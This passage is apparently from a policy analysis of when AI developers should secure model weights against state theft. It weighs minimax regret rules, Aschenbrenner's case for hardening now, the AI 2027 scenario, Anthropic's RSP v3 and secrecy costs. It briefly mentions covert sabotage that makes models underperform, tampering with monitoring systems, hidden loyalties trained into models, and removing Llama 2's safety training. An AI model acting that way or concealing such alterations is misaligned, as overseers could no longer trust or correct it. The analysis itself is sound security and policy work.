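A developer that refuses to assign weights can compare regrets instead. The regret of a schedule is its cost minus the cost of the best schedule for the view that turns out to be right. Under the minimax regret rule, the developer chooses the schedule whose largest regret is smallest. Climate researchers use this rule when their models give different results. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) treats each combination of a climate model and a discount rate as a possible state of the world. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares candidate policies by both their largest and their average regret.

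Here are the regrets of the three schedules, in billions of dollars.

| Schedule | Short view right | Middle view right | Long view right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Stage | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Wait | 1.55 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 1.55 |

Staging is the best schedule by a wide margin under this rule, as it was under averaging. A more pessimistic rule is to minimise the largest possible cost. Under that rule, building now is best, because it never costs more than $1 billion, while staging could cost $1.09 billion.

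Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that a few extreme scenarios usually decide the result of a minimax regret analysis, so the method is less neutral than its avoidance of probabilities suggests. In 2015, Britain's electricity operator considered 19 scenarios when it recommended how much generating capacity to secure for a later winter. The two most extreme scenarios alone determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts.

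The developer's choice is just as sensitive. The table above treats each view as a scenario, so its costs still include probabilities. Suppose the developer treats each actual outcome as a scenario instead. If the capability arrives and the trigger is late, staging costs $3 billion and building now costs $1 billion, so staging has a regret of $2 billion. If the capability never arrives, building now costs $1 billion and waiting costs nothing, so building now has a regret of $1 billion. The largest regret is then $1 billion for building now, $2 billion for staging and $4 billion for waiting. The same rule, with the same costs, therefore selects building now.

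An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose someone adds a fourth plan to the table of views, which costs $0.2 billion if the short view is right and $2 billion if either of the others is. Its largest regret is $1.74 billion, so it would not be chosen under the rule. But it lowers the best possible cost on the short view, which raises the largest regret to $0.89 billion for staging and only $0.80 billion for building now, so building now wins. A manager or contractor who wanted to start construction could exploit this, so the board should settle the list of options before anyone calculates the regrets.

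Anderson and Zachary suggest a middle course, in which the planner states only rough limits on the probabilities and guards against the worst case within them. Suppose the developer says nothing about when dangerous AI will arrive, but is confident that its trigger would be late at most a quarter of the time. The largest expected regret is then $0.5 billion for staging and still $1 billion for building now. Staging is again the better choice, as it is at any limit below one half. A developer can partly check such a limit by working out when its trigger would have fired for models it has already built.

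## The dispute over hardening against states at once

Most of those calculations favour paying for the slow groundwork and waiting for a trigger before building. Several writers on AI security think this is too slow and want developers to commit to the whole programme now. Others think a company cannot fully protect itself against states, or that the protection would itself do harm.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

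Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for starting immediately in June 2024. It appears in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, and it has four premises:

- AGI may be only three or four years away;
- protecting weights against states takes many years, because it needs new hardware, differently designed data centres and repeated rounds of testing;
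- once governments understand what AGI is worth, stealing it will become the top priority of every intelligence service;
- a theft at the wrong moment would be catastrophic.

He most fears a theft just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. A country that stole a model able to do AI research could start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind. The American lead would vanish, and both sides would race without time for safety precautions. A developer that had not prepared would have to choose between continuing with exposed weights and stopping for years to improve its security.

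Aschenbrenner wants developers to protect their methods even sooner than their weights. He estimates that a few years of secret improvements could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power, whereas export controls raise Chinese costs perhaps threefold. He thinks developers can keep these secrets because only dozens of people need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms already protect strategies that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

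Jeffrey Ladish supports the last two premises with examples. His *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors, even though the American government had strong reasons to protect them. His research group also removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model anyone can download, for a few hundred dollars. A thief could probably do the same to a stolen model. Ladish adds that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful with it.

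Some people would tie security requirements to a model's capabilities instead of a date. A talk titled *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* suggests that developers might need security against state attackers once a model can automate AI research. A stricter version would require SL5 earlier, when AI makes research several times faster.

The premise about catastrophic loss matters more than the one about short timelines. In the earlier cost comparison, an exposed year cost $2 billion, and building now was cheapest only if the chance of an early arrival exceeded 68%. If an exposed year cost $50 billion, that threshold would fall to about 8%, and building now would be cheapest even at the 9% chance that the simple formula gives for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

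Aschenbrenner's plan is more gradual than his language suggests. He thinks the Chinese government is probably not yet convinced about AGI, so developers only have to stay ahead of its efforts. They would first guard against ordinary economic espionage, then move to extreme measures over the next couple of years with government help. The main difference from a staged plan is that he would commit to the whole programme without waiting for a trigger.

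His predictions have a mixed record. He wrote that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, but no such leak had been publicly proven when that period ended in June 2026. He also expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but by 2026 Chinese models were only months behind. If China narrowed the gap through undetected theft, he was right about security. But if its researchers found the same methods themselves or learned from the outputs of American models, protecting secrets better would have preserved less of the lead than he expected.

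### The scenario in AI 2027

Dean's security forecast defines level 5 for weights as a 95% chance of stopping an OC5 attempt to steal them in under two months. RAND's OC5 operations can last for years, so Dean's level 5 may be easier to reach than RAND's SL5. His estimate of twelve months to reach level 5 is therefore not directly comparable with RAND's five years for SL5.

In the scenario, the leading American developer has level 3 protection for its weights in December 2026. China steals the developer's best model in early 2027, and the American government finds out within a month. With the government's help, the developer reaches level 4 by August and level 5 by December.

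AI also does much of the company's research. In Dean's figures, it makes that research five times as fast in April 2027, 25 times as fast in August and a thousand times as fast in December. The company can therefore cut the number of people with access to its latest methods from about 2,000 to 100 in a year. A company that still depended on those researchers could not do this without severely damaging its work.

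Dean based some of his assumptions on two anonymous polls taken at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, where 27 of the 30 participants responded.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No company will achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
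| With a government budget above $100 billion, SL5 for a whole frontier developer would take less than six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

People who attend a workshop on AI security may be more worried about theft than other security professionals. The last statement also concerns only a six-month period, so participants who expected the work to take one year and those who expected ten would both have disagreed with it.

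The second poll, in January 2025, had only ten participants. They gave a 47% chance that the government would discover a 2027 theft within a month. They gave a 33% chance that, if the government discovered that China had stolen a model skilled at hacking, it would intervene urgently to bring security to SL5 within six months. Together, these answers imply about a 15% chance of such a fast response. Dean allowed twelve months instead of six, and raised the chance of quick discovery because his scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement. The response in AI 2027 is still more favourable than most participants seem to have expected.

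The next table compares what Dean assumed for late 2026 with events up to December.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading American developer reaches level 3 for weights | Outside estimates put leading developers at SL3 or just below |
| AI doubles the speed of the leading company's research | METR estimated a factor of about 1.9 at Anthropic |
| The best model can do half of the hacking tasks that take five experts five hours | In May, Mythos Preview captured a test network in 6 of 10 attempts, a job AISI thought would take one expert 20 hours |
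| China has begun merging its AI companies into one national project | In September, American agencies still named six separate companies |
| China is about six months behind | In June, a Chinese open-weight model matched the hacking ability of an American model from February |

The scenario has been fairly accurate about the speed of AI progress and less accurate about China's organisation. Its central event is still in the future. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that Chinese theft of frontier weights was "quite plausible", but nobody has publicly shown that it has happened.

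The later part of the timetable now looks too fast. Kokotajlo's latest median forecast for an automated coder is around mid-2028, so the AI help that the twelve-month sprint depends on would probably arrive about a year later than in the scenario. A developer should not plan on having that help in 2027.

### Whether SL5 can arrive in time

Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, opposes rushing to harden against states. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day as the new policy, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the most dangerous capability thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights against states in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

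Karnofsky also says that people at Anthropic felt urgency about ASL-3, the protections it introduced in 2025, because they could see how to carry out the plan. The next level set an impossible target, so they could either try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* likewise describes an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

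He still thinks protecting weights is extremely important, but doubts that it is the best security priority. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting the data that can leave its network, and he worries that it neglected less exciting work that would help against many threats. The company's lapses in the spring of 2026, all failures of ordinary security, support his concern.

However, missing a deadline is a poor reason to delay the work further, because each year of delay adds a year of exposure. Karnofsky could, without contradiction, oppose promising to stop training until SL5 is ready and still support ordering chip features and designing a secure site now.

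Partial protection also helps, because it reduces the number of groups that can steal a model. Suppose ten groups can defeat a developer's present security, and each has an independent 10% chance of stealing the weights in a year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 65%. If better security stops all but two groups, the chance falls to 19%. Those two would probably be leading states, which have their own reasons to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists.

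A partial defence may achieve much less if it leaves a large gap. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* criticises the exception for insiders that Anthropic added to its security standard in May 2025. Many outside attackers can hack an employee's account or devices, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. A developer that settles for partial protection should therefore count the attackers who could still succeed through its employees.

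If no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, as some RAND experts believed, it would make sense to plan for theft. A developer could agree with the government on how to report a stolen model, and give early access to its strongest models to people who can fix software or prepare medical defences against attacks a thief might make. These measures are useful even if SL5 works. But they depend on somebody noticing the theft, and participants in Dean's second poll gave slightly less than even odds that this would happen within a month.

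### If rivals are close behind anyway

A theft saves a rival little time if the rival could build a similar model within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June for anyone to download, matched models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at autonomous tasks. If rivals stay this close, a developer could spend billions of dollars on security to protect a lead of a few months.

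A lead of a few months may matter more as AI speeds up research. At 1.9 times the normal research speed, a four-month lead equals about seven and a half months of normal progress. At the 25-fold speed that Dean assumes for August 2027, it would equal more than eight years. People who expect AI to speed up research that much can therefore accept that China is close behind and still consider theft a disaster.

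Thiergart replies differently, arguing that an even race makes sabotage more attractive. If one side damages the other's models just as research becomes automated, the victim might never catch up. Covert sabotage could also slow a developer gradually by making its models perform worse than they should. Other countries with strong hackers would have their own reasons to attack, whatever China's position.

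Her argument changes which measures come first. A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from putting harmful data in, and a developer can't similarly cap incoming data because training needs so much of it. A developer that fears sabotage more than theft should spend more on screening training data and checking that nobody has altered its models or monitoring systems.

Better security might also encourage countries to race. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that securing weights makes winning more valuable, because the loser can't just steal the winner's model. The post presents this as a possible effect but doesn't say it is likely. Aschenbrenner expects the reverse, because a leak leaves the two sides nearly tied, and he thinks a lead of one or two years would give the leader time to work on safety. Such a lead helps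 only if the leader slows down.

### Slowing down while others do not

Anthropic cites competition as a reason not to harden alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the rewritten policy, Anthropic says that one company would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve some of the strongest protections, such as robustness against misuse by state-level actors. In the policy itself, Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

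Karnofsky goes further and denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain by cooperating. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. A pause also might not alarm the public, because the evidence of danger may remain unclear for a long time. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

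Aschenbrenner agrees that security can hurt a single company, but he doesn't think the country should accept the result. He argues that if every American developer accepted restrictions that slowed its work by 10%, the country would keep most of its progress instead of giving all of it away. He also expects the government to impose strict security eventually, and thinks a sudden crackdown would slow research far more than gradual preparation.

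His calculation depends on how large the lead is and how much of China's progress comes from leaks. A 10% slowdown sets the leader back 1.2 months each year, so a four-month lead would disappear in a little over three years if China's pace did not change. If leaks provide more than a tenth of China's progress, stopping them would slow China more than the restrictions slow the leader. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that share.

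Mowshowitz and others have criticized the decision to abandon the commitments. Karnofsky replies that no frontier company would have paused for long under such a policy, so it is better to admit this early. Anthropic's November delay is too short to prove him wrong.

### Companies or governments

Aschenbrenner doubts that companies can protect their model weights from states on their own. A security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10 percent. Governments can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison, and draw on what their intelligence services know.

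Ladish agrees that government help is essential but would not leave the whole task to governments. Hackers have broken into American agencies too, including the NSA and the FBI, and he thinks most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies. So he prefers a partnership, perhaps with the government securing the computing facilities.

A national project would also start with the industry's existing equipment. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a project built from today's supply chain could have Chinese backdoors in its data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years. Thiergart thinks there is no time to move production and wants extra controls to make up for parts and people that nobody can fully trust. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the SL5 Task Force already has more than 50 participants, including developers,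 chip suppliers and national security leaders, working on such problems.

Whoever ends up in charge, a developer can design its site and fix its ordinary security without waiting for the government.

### What secrecy would cost

Strong security also limits how many people can see what a developer is doing. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify exclusive access to powerful AI as one way a small group could seize power. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy makes both concentrated power and loss of control over AI more likely. Ladish, who wants the government involved, is quite worried about a government monopoly on the technology.

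The most detailed alternative is the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026), which would protect weights against states but publish nearly all the methods. Outside researchers could then check the companies' safety arguments and look for hidden loyalties trained into a model. Officials who write the rules could also consult these researchers, whereas if methods stay secret they can consult only experts employed by the companies they regulate. Publication would also remove much of the reason to race for better methods, since competitors would see any new method at once.

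The plan includes very rough estimates of how much progress in methods would leak under each approach:

- about 67% if developers publish nearly everything;
- about 47% if researchers work inside a security boundary but can leave, and auditors publish edited reports;
- about 14% if researchers must stay inside and cannot communicate with the outside.

Its authors say they are not security experts. But by their numbers, the middle option gives up a lot of outside scrutiny to reduce leaks by only 20 percentage points, and a large reduction requires conditions that few researchers would accept.

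The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* assumes an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI progress and inspect each other's data centres. No such agreement exists today, so a developer that published its methods on its own would give competitors everything that Aschenbrenner wants to keep from them.

Even so, the distinction between weights and methods is useful now. A developer can lock up its weights and still publish test results or let outside evaluators work on site. Secrecy about methods and internal experiments hinders outside scrutiny more, so a developer should restrict only the details that would help a thief most and decide in advance who outside the company may inspect the rest.

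### Who should pay

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes rewarding secure data centres with faster connections to the electricity grid. Connections can take years. By February 2026 the utility Dominion had about 70 gigawatts of large connection requests, nearly three times its record peak demand. IFP (2026) asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to offer a fast track to data centres that can cut their consumption when necessary and meet binding security rules. The rules would require separate networks, strict control of suppliers' remote access and regular outside inspection, among other measures.

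The proposed rules cover only systems that affect the grid, such as those that manage a data centre's power use. An attacker who controlled these systems could destabilise the grid by switching gigawatts of demand on and off within a fraction of a second. The rules would do little to prevent the theft of model weights.

A government could extend the bargain to protecting model weights. Thiergart suggests tying cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to a developer's security level. Letting a developer open a data centre sooner could be a valuable reward. The Carnegie Endowment estimated, as an illustration, that opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million. If the cost grows in proportion to size, opening a one-gigawatt site a year sooner would be worth over $5 billion, more than the $4 billion of security spending in the earlier example of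 a $20 billion site. The government would have to inspect the security before granting the reward, or developers would take the faster connection and postpone the security work.

Official action has lagged behind the threat. FERC promised in April 2026 to act on grid connections by the end of June. The grid's technical standards body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, issued a voluntary guideline in May and promised to file binding standards by the end of the year. IFP expected no enforceable duties before 2028, and security was not among the priorities for the first phase. In June, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its newest models, according to Axios.

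Other official steps by December 2026 included the June memorandum on partnerships with AI companies, the draft guidance on data centres, public warnings about distillation, and sanctions on the entities linked to Linwei Ding. None of them requires or funds SL5.

People who want taxpayers to contribute can point out that the public would suffer most of the harm from a theft. Others will object that companies that create a danger for profit should pay to contain it. Public money would probably give the government more control over the sites, which worries opponents of concentrated power.

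The government could reasonably fund what every developer needs but none has enough reason to buy alone, such as research on secure chips, a shared pilot site and realistic tests by government hackers. Developers would pay for their own buildings and staff.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, while others depend on what people care about.

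| Disagreement | Kind | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How long SL5 takes | Fact | Building a pilot site and timing the work |
| Whether SL5 would stop a top-priority state operation | Fact | Realistic attacks by a state's own hackers |
| How much restrictions slow research | Fact | Measured trials with a few teams |
| Whether rivals catch up through theft or their own work | Fact | Intelligence findings, most of them secret |
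| Whether a longer lead would make AI safer | Mostly fact | A binding promise about how the leader would use the time |
| Whether theft or concentrated power is the greater danger | Both | Estimates of each risk, then a judgement about which harm is worse |
| Whether a company should accept costs that its rivals refuse | Mostly value | Evidence of how rivals respond, though it cannot decide what the company owes others |
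| Who should pay | Mostly value | A political decision |

Values also affect numbers that look factual, especially the expected loss from a theft. Aschenbrenner counts the end of America's lead over China as a large part of that loss. Someone who doesn't value the lead might count only the attacks and accidents from a stolen model, and would reach a lower figure and a later start date from the same forecast. A board should therefore record whose losses it is counting before using the figure to choose a schedule.
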